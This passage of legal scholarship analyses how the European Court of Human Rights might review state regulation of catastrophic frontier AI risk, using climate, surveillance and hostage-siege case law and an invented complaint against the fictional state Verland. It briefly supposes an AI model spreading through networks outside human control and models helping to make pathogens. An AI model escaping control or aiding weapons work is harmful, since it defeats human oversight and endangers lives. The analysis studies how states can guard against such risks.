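The argument is strongest when the benefits are lives saved. Article 2 protects someone who might die in a car crash or of lung disease as much as someone who might die in an AI catastrophe. If strict rules on AI delay safer cars and new drugs, people's rights are at stake on both sides, as they were in *Evans*. Nobody knows how large the benefits or the danger are, and states share no method of comparing them. In *Hatton* and *Evans*, the Court left the balance between competing interests largely to the state. On this view, it should also leave the acceptable level of AI risk largely to the state, and should not apply the reduced margin for climate goals.

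A calculation shows why judges might want to leave this decision to the state. Suppose that strict AI rules would cause 100,000 deaths a year by delaying useful technology, but would remove all risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. The rules would prevent as many expected deaths as they cause if the yearly chance of that catastrophe were 1 in 80,000. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, they would prevent 8 million expected deaths a year, but if it were 1 in 10 million, they would prevent only 800. Credible people's estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 80,000, and a court has no good way to choose between them.

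However, the 100,000 figure is invented. A government would have to support a real figure with evidence of what would be lost under a particular rule, not just general evidence that AI is useful.

### Fossil fuels were useful too

Fossil fuels have heated homes, powered hospitals and moved food for more than a century, and their benefits are larger and better documented than those of AI so far. The Court still reduced states' margin of appreciation in setting climate goals, so large benefits do not guarantee that a state will have wide discretion over the level of protection.

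A government could fairly reply that by 2024 European states had already weighed the benefits of fossil fuels and accepted the commitments to carbon neutrality on which the Court relied. States have not yet weighed the benefits of AI in a similar way and agreed on the result. Countries can also replace much of their coal and gas with other energy sources, but it is less clear what would replace a frontier model.

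The comparison therefore shows that benefits do not automatically widen the margin over goals, but it does not establish that the margin over AI goals is narrow. It also suggests that benefits should count in the choice of means. A state that must reach carbon neutrality may still allow the uses of fuel it values most to continue for longer, because it has a wide margin over means. Similarly, a state with a firm limit on catastrophic AI risk could choose the rules that sacrifice the fewest useful applications.

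### Which benefits regulation would cost

The Court's reasoning in *Marper* suggests a better reply, which is that the relevant benefits are those people would lose under the rule in question. These may be a small part of what AI offers. A law against releasing general-purpose models that can help someone make a pathogen would not stop Waymo from running its driverless taxis. Trials of rentosertib could also continue, since its developer has already found the drug.

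Scientific research is a harder case, because many researchers use general-purpose models in their work. But regulation makes them lose only the difference between the model they have and the one they would otherwise have had. Suppose a regulator makes a developer hold back a model that has failed its safety tests, and the developer releases a safer one a month later. Users have lost a month's access to a better model, but they could still use the old one. Regulation could cause longer delays, but a government should have to estimate them before relying on them.

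The Court reasoned similarly in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020). After a man was convicted of driving with excess alcohol, police in Northern Ireland kept his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The government argued that the more data the police kept, the more crime they would prevent. The Court replied that this argument would in practice justify storing information on the whole population and their dead relatives. A general claim that more AI saves more lives has the same flaw, since it would justify releasing any model, however dangerous.

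This reply is weaker if the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. A model that can analyse how viruses spread might help one person design a vaccine and another start a pandemic. Giving access only to trusted laboratories could preserve much of the benefit, but probably not all. A government would then have to choose between lives the model could save and lives it could endanger, and the argument for deference would be much stronger. In *Gaughran* the European Court of Human Rights also reiterated that a state does not fail the test merely because a less restrictive system was possible. A government would have similar latitude in choosing among reasonable restrictions on AI.

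### Economic interests against mass death

In *Hatton*, the money airlines earned from night flights was enough to outweigh some people's lost sleep, but a similar sum would not necessarily outweigh a risk of mass death. The dissenters argued that the more important the right, the less a state may interfere with it. The majority's reasoning is consistent with this, because the majority compared disturbed sleep with a more intimate interest before deciding how much discretion to allow. The residents could also escape the noise by moving to a quieter area, which would not protect anyone from a worldwide pandemic.

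The text of the Convention supports this distinction. In *Hatton* the Court relied on the words "the economic well-being of the country" in Article 8, and Article 2 has no similar wording. The authorities' limited resources still matter under Article 2, but taking them into account is different from letting a company's profits offset a danger to life. Time saved at work and higher operating profits would therefore do little to widen the margin in a case about catastrophe.

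The distinction does not answer the argument about lives saved. A government could also point out that researchers can count the reduction in road injuries, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. That is a real advantage in court. But the government cannot consistently treat the victims of a future catastrophe as too uncertain to protect while relying on unidentified patients who might benefit from drugs that no company has yet discovered.

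The reply based on *Marper* is the most persuasive of these. It excludes most of the benefits that governments cite, because rules on the most dangerous models would not affect them. The comparison with fossil fuels answers only a sweeping claim, and the point about economic interests does not rebut the argument about lives. A government that could show that a specific rule would result in many deaths should have a wide margin in deciding exactly where to set its risk level, but it would still need to set one. In both *Hatton* and *Evans*, the United Kingdom had studied the problem, consulted the public and adopted rules before it asked the Court to defer to them.

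### Whether *Marper* can carry a rule for states that lead in AI

The "pioneer role" sentence appeals to an applicant because it refers to new technologies in general. The Council of Europe has applied it to AI in its handbook. *New technologies* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights factsheet summarising cases, includes it among the few passages it takes from the judgment. Neither document binds the judges. In *Gaughran*, the Court followed *Marper* on the importance of consensus but did not repeat the sentence in its reasoning on whether the police could keep the data.

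The subject matter of *Marper* is a smaller obstacle to applying the case to AI than it seems. In *Marper* the state itself was storing personal data, whereas an AI complaint would be about the state's failure to control a company. But in *Hatton* and *Evans* the Court explained that broadly similar principles apply whether a state interferes with a right or fails to protect it. The idea of a special responsibility also isn't limited to DNA, because a country that is first to use a technology will usually be the first to see what can go wrong.

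A more serious limit on the sentence is that the Court attributed the narrower margin to the strong consensus among other states and mentioned the special responsibility afterwards. It did not explain what that responsibility would require without such a consensus. For frontier AI, no settled European practice defines an acceptable level of risk, so an applicant could not show, as S. and Marper did, that the state had gone further than nearly every other European state.

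*Marper* therefore supports a modest rule that a state leading in AI cannot claim extra discretion because it is ahead, or dismiss other countries' safeguards because their industries are less advanced. It has to weigh the benefits against the dangers itself. A government that promotes its country as a leader in AI would have trouble denying that the rule applies to it. But the case does not set a level of protection, and one sentence about police records is weak support for a narrower margin over goals.

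*Gaughran* adds a practical requirement that may matter more, which is that a state's assessment must keep up with technology. The UK Supreme Court had upheld the retention of the man's photograph because the police kept it on a local database and could not search it against other photographs. By the time the case reached Strasbourg, that assumption appeared to be out of date because the technology had changed, and this was one of the reasons the Court did not defer to the national judges. An assessment of a frontier model can become outdated within months. A government that carefully weighed the benefits and risks of one generation of models could lose its claim to deference if it relied on the same assessment for the next.

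## Bulk interception and counter-terrorism: whether national security widens discretion

A government defending a lenient AI policy could cite national security as well as economic growth and new medicines. Armed forces and intelligence services want capable models, and a state that holds back its own developers may fall behind its rivals. Judges are usually reluctant to overrule ministers on defence. The European Court of Human Rights gives states a wide margin of appreciation for only some kinds of security decision.

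### Bulk interception in the United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights gave its clearest statement of how the margin works in the Grand Chamber judgment *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). British intelligence services collected cross-border communications in bulk, searched them automatically for terms such as email addresses, and had analysts read some of the results. Campaign groups and journalists complained that this violated their right to private life under Article 8.

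In paragraph 347 the Court held that states have a wide margin in deciding what type of interception system they need to protect national security, but that their margin in operating it "must be narrower". The Court allowed the wide margin because of the threats that states face from terrorists, criminal networks and hostile governments, many of which use technology to avoid detection. It narrowed the margin over operations because officials could easily abuse the system. It warned that secret surveillance could "undermine or even destroy" the democratic processes it was meant to defend.

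The Court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess at each stage whether the interception is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. The operation must also have independent supervision and a later review. In the United Kingdom a government minister had authorised the interception. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8, according to the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

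The British and Dutch governments argued that having to justify search terms in the authorisation would seriously weaken interception. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that listing every term might not be feasible, but it still required the authorisation to identify the types of term.

Norway, which intervened in the case, argued for a wide margin because intelligence services have to keep pace with rapid changes in technology. Governments could make the same argument about AI. The Court left the choice of system to states, but it also saw technological change as a reason for stronger protection. Its two earlier judgments on bulk interception were more than ten years old, and people had since moved much more of their lives online.

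### What would follow if AI policy were security policy

In *Big Brother Watch*, states have wide discretion over what type of interception regime to adopt, but less over how they operate it. This roughly reverses the pattern in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where states have little discretion over their climate aims and much over the measures to achieve them.

If a court treated AI regulation as security policy, a government could claim a wide margin in deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept, and judges would concentrate on how the government supervised developers. Compared with the climate rule, this would hurt applicants who thought the accepted level of risk was too high and help those who complained that nobody independent was checking the models. By analogy with interception, the latter could ask for independent approval before a company releases a dangerous model, supervision while people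 use it, and a later review. The analogy is imperfect because the Court designed those safeguards to protect people from their own government's spying.

The reversal is also only partial. Nobody in *Big Brother Watch* disputed the goal of protecting national security. In paragraph 338, the Court gave states a wide margin in "choosing how best to achieve" that goal, so bulk interception is itself a means. The Court reviewed the daily operation of bulk interception more strictly than the choice to use it. It did not hold that a state may decide how much protection people's lives deserve, so the judgment is weak authority for giving states a wide margin in setting the protective goal of AI regulation.

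The parties' positions would also differ in an AI case. The United Kingdom relied on security to justify intruding on people's privacy. Applicants worried about an AI catastrophe would be asking the state to make them more secure, so the government could not present security as an interest that only it was defending.

### The Moscow theatre siege

The Court has drawn a similar line in cases where lives were at stake. On 23 October 2002 more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They booby-trapped the building, placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. More than 730 hostages survived, but by the end of 2002 investigators had counted 129 dead.

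In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths, although official experts had found no "direct causal link". The Court considered it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages had died almost simultaneously from existing health problems.

Article 2 normally allows the state to use lethal force only when "absolutely necessary". The Court said it may relax that standard when a question is far beyond its expertise and the authorities have very little time and little control over events. It accepted the decision to storm the theatre because the bombs could have killed nearly everyone inside. It also accepted the use of gas, which was dangerous but left the hostages a high chance of survival. Russian law did not specify when the security forces could use such a gas, but the Court did not consider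 this decisive, since detailed rules would probably have helped little in such an exceptional crisis.

The Court reviewed the rescue much more strictly. The authorities had about two days to prepare, controlled the area outside the theatre, and expected many casualties. But they had prepared for an explosion, so they reinforced the hospitals mainly with surgeons instead of specialists in poisoning. Most medics learned about the gas only from colleagues or the victims' symptoms. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the security forces released the gas, and one hospital then received 213 victims in half an hour. The Court held that these failures violated Article 2.

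### The Beslan school siege

On 1 September 2004 more than thirty terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in the Russian republic of North Ossetia, during a ceremony for the first day of the school year. They held more than 800 children and 300 adults for three days, and 331 people died, including 186 children, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017).

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights again accepted the decision to use force. Explosions had already killed many hostages, and the terrorists were shooting at those who fled. It also declined to question political decisions, such as whether to negotiate. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life in several other ways:

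- The authorities knew at least several days in advance that terrorists planned to attack a school or similar building in the area on 1 September. Even so, a single police officer, without a gun or a radio, was guarding more than 1,000 people at the ceremony.
- Russia took about thirty hours to formally appoint the leaders of its crisis team. Five members later testified that they had not attended the team's meetings, and nobody kept a record of its decisions.
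- There was credible evidence, which Russia failed to rebut, that its forces had fired flame-throwers, grenade launchers and a tank gun at the school while hostages were still inside.
- The official investigation never established which weapons the forces had used and when, so it could not determine whether the force was justified.

The Court criticised the anti-terrorism law more severely than it had in *Finogenov*. The law did not restrict the choice of weapons, and it gave participants in anti-terrorist operations near-blanket immunity. At Beslan the forces had used conventional weapons, for which a legislature could have written rules in advance. The Court excused the missing rules in Moscow because the crisis was sudden, whereas governments have been discussing catastrophic AI risk since at least the Bletchley summit in 2023. This weakens any argument that frontier AI, like the gas used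 in Moscow, is too new for detailed legislation.

Judges Khanlar Hajiyev and Dmitry Dedov dissented on the planning of the operation and the use of force, which they thought the Court was poorly placed to assess. But they joined the unanimous finding that Russia should have done more to prevent the attack, so even judges who favoured considerable deference in a crisis did not extend it to the period before the crisis.

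### Strategy, preparation and AI

| Case | More discretion | Closer review |
|---|---|---|
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Measures for cutting emissions | Climate aims |
| *Big Brother Watch* | Whether to intercept in bulk, and with what type of system | How the system operates |
| *Finogenov* | Storming the theatre and using gas | Evacuation and medical care |
| *Tagayeva* | Negotiating strategy and the decision to use force | Prevention, command and choice of weapons |

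A government would probably quote the statement in *Tagayeva* that political choices in fighting terrorism "remain by their nature outside" the Court's supervision, and could argue that the acceptable level of AI risk is a political choice of the same kind. But the Court's examples, which include whether to negotiate with terrorists and how to divide responsibilities between officials, are narrower choices about how to deal with a threat. In both hostage cases Russia still had to minimise the risk to life, and the Court did not suggest that it could decide for itself how many hostage deaths were acceptable.

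In *Finogenov*, the European Court of Human Rights also deferred most when officials had to decide quickly, and it reasoned that the more predictable a hazard is, the greater the duty to protect against it. Setting a limit on AI risk takes months or years, which leaves time for research and consultation, so it resembles the preparation for the rescue more than the decision to storm the theatre. In an AI emergency, such as a model spreading through computer networks outside anyone's control, a government could expect more deference about whether to shut down a data centre. Judges might still ask whether the government had decided beforehand who could order the shutdown and which services they would have to inform.

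*Tagayeva* also helps with one of the main obstacles to an AI complaint, which is showing that the applicant is a particular target. The Russian authorities did not know which school the terrorists would attack, but the Court still found a "real and immediate risk" to the people who might be at such a ceremony. It repeated that the duty to prevent crime can require general protection of society as well as protection of people identifiable in advance. Someone threatened by an AI-assisted pandemic could rely on this reasoning. However, the Russian warnings gave a date, a district and a type of target. Warnings about AI catastrophes are far less specific, so the judgment does little to show that the danger is immediate.

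### Emergencies and Article 15

Article 15 allows a state to suspend some of its obligations under the Convention in wartime or in another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The measures it takes must be strictly required by the situation and consistent with its other duties under international law. The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe which measures it has taken and why.

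The right to life stays in force even then. The only exception, for deaths from lawful acts of war, would not help a government accused of regulating a commercial AI company too weakly.

Article 8 has no such protection. This matters because the Court decided the climate case under Article 8 alone, and an AI complaint might have to rely on it too. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), prepared by its Registry and not binding on the judges, explains that states have a wide margin in deciding whether an emergency exists. Some emergencies have lasted for many years. The margin still has limits, and in 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's reliance on Article 15 because the government had not shown that post-election demonstrations threatened the life of the nation.

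A government could conceivably use Article 15 to restrict privacy during an AI emergency, for example by monitoring everyone who rents large amounts of computing power. Using the article to excuse inaction would be much harder, because the government would have to show that the emergency strictly required leaving developers unregulated, when it would more naturally be a reason to regulate them.

Applicants could also draw on the case law about when an emergency begins. The danger must be actual or imminent, but in a case about terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Court held that a state need not wait for a disaster before acting. A government that declared an AI emergency on this basis could hardly argue that the same danger was too remote to engage its duty to protect life. Without such a declaration, the argument is weaker, because permission to act early does not by itself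 create a duty to do so.

### The exclusions in European AI law

The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity.

The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. According to the Act's official explanation, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces in *Recital 24*, the Act still covers a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes, but not the army's own use of it for defence. A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties for a public chatbot by also selling it to a defence ministry.

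Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, if the police and an intelligence service both use a model to investigate a planned attack on a power station, they might be doing so for national security, public security or both.

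Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention contains a looser exclusion, under which a state need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". It omits the word "exclusively", so a government could try to bring more activities within it. But the exclusion is granted on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law. A separate paragraph places "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty altogether.

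Neither exclusion narrows the European Convention on Human Rights. A state exempt from a duty under one treaty must still perform its duties under another, unless the treaties provide otherwise. Article 1 of the human rights convention covers everyone within a state's jurisdiction and makes no general exception for defence. The Court reviewed the work of intelligence services in *Big Brother Watch* and the army's weapons in *Tagayeva*. The exclusions are some evidence that states wanted to keep control of security policy, and a government could cite them in support of a wide margin.

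For EU members, the AI Act's exclusion could even be a disadvantage in Strasbourg. The *Bosphorus* presumption protects a state only when it is carrying out binding EU obligations. A state cannot rely on it for security decisions that EU law leaves to the state.

### AI as a source of security and a threat to it

Governments have serious reasons for wanting capable models. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them before attackers use them, and intelligence services need to understand what rival states' systems can do. If strict rules drove developers abroad, a government could lose access to their models and the power to inspect them. The European Court of Human Rights called bulk interception "a valuable technological capacity" for identifying new threats, and a government could say the same of frontier AI.

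The same abilities help attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has assessed that AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are getting better at carrying them out. Neither finding shows that AI could cause mass death.

Such reports could still matter in court because they come from the state's own experts. In *Tagayeva*, the Court relied on internal police and security directives to show what the Russian authorities knew before the attack. A government whose agencies had published warnings about dangerous AI capabilities could not easily claim to be unaware of them. But it could fairly reply that the reports were evidence of cyber risk and contained little about pandemics or loss of human control.

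The argument about rival states is harder to answer, because restraint at home reduces the total risk by less than it seems to if another country will build an equally dangerous model anyway. But the duty to protect life also covers reasonable measures that would only have mitigated the harm. The argument also does little to justify releasing a dangerous model to the public, since attackers could then use it as easily as the government. It is a much stronger argument for giving a state's own security services access.

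### Military uses and commercial models

The breadth of the state's discretion should therefore depend on which decision the applicant challenges. If soldiers or police kill someone with the help of AI, the state itself has used force, and the rules on lethal force apply. If a government lets a company sell a model to millions of customers, it is regulating a private activity, as in the cases on waste and mining. Allowing the public release is not a military decision, even if the army uses the same model.

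Some projects do not fit neatly into either category. Suppose a government pays a company to develop a model for breaking into foreign computer networks and does not release it to the public. By analogy with *Big Brother Watch*, the decision to acquire this capability would probably fall within a wide margin. The Court could look more closely at who has access to the model, how the company protects it from theft, and whether anyone independent of the ministry checks these arrangements. Thieves who copied the model could do as much damage with it as with a commercial one, so its military purpose does not justify weaker safeguards.

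### Secrecy and the Court's ability to review

Secrecy may protect a government more effectively than a wide margin does, because judges cannot easily assess a decision if the state will not disclose the evidence for it. Some secrecy about frontier AI is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would also help a terrorist. In environmental cases, the Court developed a duty to publish risk studies, but applying that duty to such details would create a new danger.

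*Big Brother Watch* offers a partial solution. The Court accepted that states often cannot reveal how their surveillance works, and it judged the British system largely by its safeguards. It required intelligence services to keep detailed records for an independent supervisor. Anyone who suspects the state of intercepting their communications must be able to complain to a body that is independent of the executive and can make binding decisions and give reasons. A state could similarly let an independent inspector see classified test results while publishing the level of AI risk it accepts and its general reasons for accepting it.

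In *Finogenov* the Court did not criticise the security service for hiding its plan from the medics before the storming, because a leak could have ruined the operation. But the Court saw no good reason not to tell them about the gas immediately afterwards, when they had about ninety minutes to prepare. On this reasoning, a government might briefly conceal a dangerous flaw in an AI model while the developer repaired it, but it would need a further reason to keep hospitals or network operators uninformed once they had to deal with the consequences.

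A government that withholds evidence in Strasbourg also risks having the European Court of Human Rights draw inferences against it. In *Tagayeva* the Court found that the Russian authorities had unjustifiably denied victims access to important expert reports, sometimes citing confidentiality. The authorities also did not disclose the testimony that the commander who controlled the use of force had given to a parliamentary commission. The Court drew inferences against Russia because it had no first-hand explanation from him and the other evidence conflicted.

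The Court might be slower to draw such inferences in an AI case, because in *Tagayeva* people had died and the state held most of the evidence about how they died. Even without the inferences, a government that classified its only assessment of catastrophic AI risk and showed it to no independent body would find it hard to prove that it had weighed the danger at all.

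## A hypothetical complaint against a state that hosts a frontier AI developer

Verland is an invented country that belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the European Union, so its government cannot answer a complaint by pointing to the AI Office in Brussels. One company in its capital builds frontier AI models.

Verland's prime minister has told the UN General Assembly that AI could cause mass death. Druzin and colleagues record a similar real statement from September 2023, when Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, told the Assembly that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".

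Verland also has an AI institute that tests the company's models before release, but only with the company's consent. No law sets a tolerable level of risk, makes the tests compulsory or lets a minister stop a release. After a public consultation, the government published a paper comparing legislation with voluntary testing. The government chose voluntary testing for now because it feared the company would leave.

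An association of 3,000 Verland residents asks the national courts to order the government to act. The courts refuse to hear the case. The association then complains to the European Court of Human Rights under Articles 2 and 8 that Verland has set no limit on catastrophic AI risk and has no effective control over the company.

### Who could bring the hypothetical case

A complaint by an individual resident would almost certainly fail. In climate cases, the European Court of Human Rights requires an individual to show a high intensity of exposure to the harm, and a pressing need for personal protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The Court calls this threshold "especially high". According to Columbia Law School, no individual had met it by February 2026, often because they lacked medical evidence.

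A resident of Verland might satisfy the condition about protection more easily than the four Swiss women did. The Court thought the women could cope with heatwaves through the adaptation measures available to them, whereas few people could protect themselves from an engineered pandemic. But the resident could not show an unusual level of exposure, because everyone in Verland faces much the same risk. The Court refused to treat everyone at risk from climate change as a potential victim, since that category could cover "virtually anybody". For future violations, it normally demands "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the applicant will personally be affected.

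The association has a better chance. Under paragraph 502 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established in the country, has the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. Its members do not have to qualify as victims. The Verland courts' refusal to hear the case would also help, because the Court counted the Swiss women's lack of access to a court in their association's favour. The association should send Strasbourg its statutes and membership figures. Climate Case Chart's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* reports that the Court left open whether the Austrian organisation had standing after the organisation failed to submit such documents.

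The main obstacle is that the Court has confined this rule to climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about toxic waste in Campania, it explained that it had made the exception because climate change is a common concern of humankind and shifts burdens between generations. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) lists this restriction among the three aspects of the judgment that most deserve attention.

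The association could reply that an AI catastrophe would also concern all of humankind. A stronger argument is that residents in the Italian case could complain in their own names, as the Court noted, and several had done so. No resident of Verland could, so if the Court denied the association standing, nobody could bring the complaint. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the judges worried that strict rules on victims could leave even "obvious deficiencies or dysfunctions in government action" without judicial review.

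This problem extends beyond catastrophes. The international lawyer Shany (2025) argues in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* that AI's harms are often so dispersed and hard to trace that enforcement centred on individual victims is largely ineffective.

Even so, the Court would probably declare the complaint inadmissible. It has created one exception for associations, in climate cases, and has declined to widen it. If the Court accepted that the association had standing, Article 8 would probably apply too, because in climate cases the same criteria decide both questions. Article 2 would still require a "real and imminent" risk to life, so the judges might leave it aside, as they did in the Swiss case. The discussion below assumes that the complaint is admissible.

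### Sorting Verland's choices into goals and means

No court has sorted AI policies into goals and means. As a rough test, a measure is a means if the government could replace it with a different one and the public would face about the same risk.

| Verland's choice | Goal or means | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to limit catastrophic risk at all | Goal | Corresponds to a state's commitment to combating climate change |
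| How strict the limit is | Goal | Determines how much danger the public bears |
| By when the limit applies | Mostly a goal | A limit without a date may never protect anyone |
| Licensing | Means | Inspections and a power to block releases could give similar control |
| Compute thresholds | Usually a means | They select which models a regulator examines, but a cap on training is closer to a goal |
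| Mandatory testing | Means | The state can choose the tests, though it needs some evidence of the risk |
| Liability | Means | The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care |
| Moratorium | A means in form, largely a goal in effect | Rules out most of the risk from new models |

The moratorium is the hardest to classify as a goal or a means. Suppose Verland banned the training of any model more capable than those already on the market. The ban would be one policy among several, but by adopting it the government would also decide that the extra risk from more capable models should be close to zero. It could no longer choose between a yearly risk limit of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million. The ban would not settle the goal completely, because existing models could still cause harm.

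The state's goal may be clearer from the condition for ending the ban than from the ban itself. If the law lifts the ban once the company proves that the risk is below a certain level, that level is the goal and the ban is a means of enforcing it. If the ban ends after six months whatever happens, the state has only postponed choosing a goal.

The Austrian climate decision suggests that the Court would treat a moratorium as a means. The Court treated a ban on selling fossil fuels that way, even though a complete ban would also have determined much of Austria's climate target. The association should therefore ask for a limit on the risk and let the government work out whether anything short of a moratorium could meet that limit.

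The function of a compute threshold depends on how the law uses it. If Verland requires extra tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, the threshold only identifies which models need closer scrutiny. If Verland forbids training above that amount, the threshold is a substitute for a limit on risk.

Climate law can set deadlines by date, such as carbon neutrality by 2050, because scientists can estimate how quickly the remaining carbon budget will run out. For AI, the limit has to apply before the company releases a model that could exceed it, and nobody knows whether that release is months or years away.

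Testing and liability are both means, but Verland could not treat them as interchangeable. Without tests, it would have no evidence of whether it was meeting its goal, and the Court expects such evidence from states in climate cases. Liability gives the company an incentive to avoid harm, but no company could pay compensation for a million deaths, and nobody could bring a claim after human extinction. A state with a wide margin over means could include liability in its policy, but could hardly rely on liability alone.

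### If the Court applied the full climate standard

Under the full climate standard, Verland would have little discretion over the limit and much over how to enforce it. The association would argue that the gravity and irreversibility of an AI catastrophe justify this, as they did for climate change. Translated from paragraph 550 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the standard would require Verland to:

- state how much risk it tolerates, as a probability or as capability thresholds with required safeguards, and when the limit takes effect;
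- set stricter safeguards for each significant increase in capability;
- produce evidence that the company is complying;
- revise the limit as better evidence appears;
- legislate in good time.

On the hypothetical facts, Verland would lose. A single gap in its regulation would not necessarily decide the case, but Verland has set no limit that it could enforce or revise, and it depends on the company's cooperation for evidence. The prime minister acknowledged the danger in a speech, which makes the lack of a limit harder to excuse.

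The judges would probably not go this far. They reduced the margin over climate goals partly because states had accepted commitments to carbon neutrality, whereas Verland has acknowledged a danger but not committed to any level of protection. Shany also warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to adapt old treaties to AI through interpretation. This warning is especially relevant here because the Court would have to extend its rules on both standing and goals in a single case.

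### If the Court strictly reviewed only the framework

The Court could instead examine closely whether Verland has an effective system for controlling the danger, and let the government decide how much risk to accept. This standard rests on principles the Court developed in cases on waste and industry, so it doesn't depend on treating AI like climate change.

Verland would need the kind of rules, supervision and published studies that those cases require. The government could decide whether to license the company or inspect each model. It could also accept more risk than the association would like, provided that the rules reflected the size of the danger.

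Verland would probably lose under this standard too, because its testing is voluntary. According to paragraph 538 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, states "must make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" to protect people whose lives a dangerous activity might threaten. In Verland the company can refuse a test, or fail one and release the model anyway.

The government could argue that it already has a framework, since its criminal law punishes anyone who spreads a disease and its product law makes companies pay for defects. This argument is weak because the Court expects rules geared to the activity, and neither law lets anyone examine a model before release. A much stronger argument is that an AI catastrophe is too uncertain to count as the kind of danger involved in the older cases. The prime minister admitted in the speech that a catastrophe is possible but did not say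 how likely it is.

If the complaint reached the merits, the Court would most plausibly apply this standard. It would let the judges find a violation without choosing a number, and Verland could comply by passing a law of its own design. The association might be disappointed, because a lenient law could be enough. The judgment would also partly punish Verland for having been frank about the danger. Other governments might respond by saying less in public, although their duty also covers dangers they ought to have known about.

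### If the whole field got a wide margin

The government would ask for a wide margin over both the limit and the measures. It would cite the benefits of AI, the disagreement among experts and the lack of any common European limit. It could also rely on paragraph 449 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where the Court gave special weight to national policy-makers on questions that divide opinion in a democracy.

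The judges would then focus on how Verland reached its decision. Verland consulted the public, compared the options and gave reasons, so it would probably win.

Even a wide margin has limits. In the Austrian case, the European Court of Human Rights recorded that Austria's Constitutional Court had held that the margin does not cover "a complete lack of adequate protection measures" or measures that are manifestly inadequate. This test comes from a national court, but it fits the Strasbourg cases on waste and mining. Voluntary testing provides some protection, and the association would struggle to argue that it is manifestly inadequate while the company cooperates. If the company had once refused the tests and still released a model, the government's defence would look much weaker.

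### Changing one fact at a time

**A treaty sets a red line.** Suppose Verland ratifies a treaty that forbids the release of models that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The Court cannot enforce that treaty, but it interprets the Convention in light of commitments that states have voluntarily accepted. The association could now argue that Verland has a goal as firmly established as carbon neutrality, and a reduced margin over biological weapons would become plausible. Verland could still choose its tests and penalties, but it could not decide that some substantial help was acceptable. Its margin over loss of human control would stay the same, because the treaty does not cover that risk.

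If most European states ratified the treaty and Verland did not, the association could still make the same argument, but it would be weaker. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court held that it may take account of treaties that the respondent state has not ratified.

**A serious incident occurs.** Suppose that, in the original case, a group uses the company's model to make a pathogen, and forty people in Verland die before doctors contain it. Their relatives could complain themselves, without an exception for associations, because the strict climate test does not apply to people who have already suffered a specific loss. Article 2 would clearly apply, and the relatives would not have to prove that compulsory tests would have prevented the deaths.

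The Court would then very probably find that Verland had lacked an effective framework. But forty deaths from misuse would not show how likely a catastrophe that kills millions is, and they would provide little evidence about loss of control. The judges would still have no basis for setting a general limit. A near miss, in which the authorities caught the group in time, would strengthen the evidence of danger but might leave the association with the same standing problem.

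Suppose Verland's defence ministry commissions the model and the company never releases it. By analogy with *Big Brother Watch*, the complaint would cover only how the ministry guards and supervises the model. If an independent inspector checked its security, Verland would probably win. If nobody did, the association would have a reasonable case in principle but might never obtain the evidence to prove it.

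### How far a ruling against Verland would reach

A judgment would formally bind only Verland, although other European governments would study it. Verland might comply slowly. More than two years after the climate judgment, Greenpeace Schweiz said that Switzerland had still not remedied the violations. That is the applicants' view, not a finding by the Committee of Ministers.

People outside Verland could not use the same route. In two 2025 decisions, Columbia Law School reports, the Court rejected complaints by Italian residents against more than thirty other European states over their climate policies. It held that climate change does not bring people abroad within a state's jurisdiction. An Italian threatened by Verland's company could argue that AI is different, because every country emits greenhouse gases but Verland alone controls the source of this danger. The argument has some force,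 but the Court looks mainly at whether a state controls the territory or the person, and Verland controls neither.

The larger gap is that the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, are not parties to the Convention. Verland could set conditions for selling foreign models in its market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training them. If its own developer moved to California to escape a new law, Verland might comply fully with the judgment while its residents faced about the same danger as before.

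### The right to life in the International Covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, binds more states than the European Convention, and its Article 6 protects the right to life in similar terms. The Covenant has more than 170 parties, including the United States, which ratified it in 1992, and every member of the Council of Europe. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so China has no treaty obligation under Article 6.

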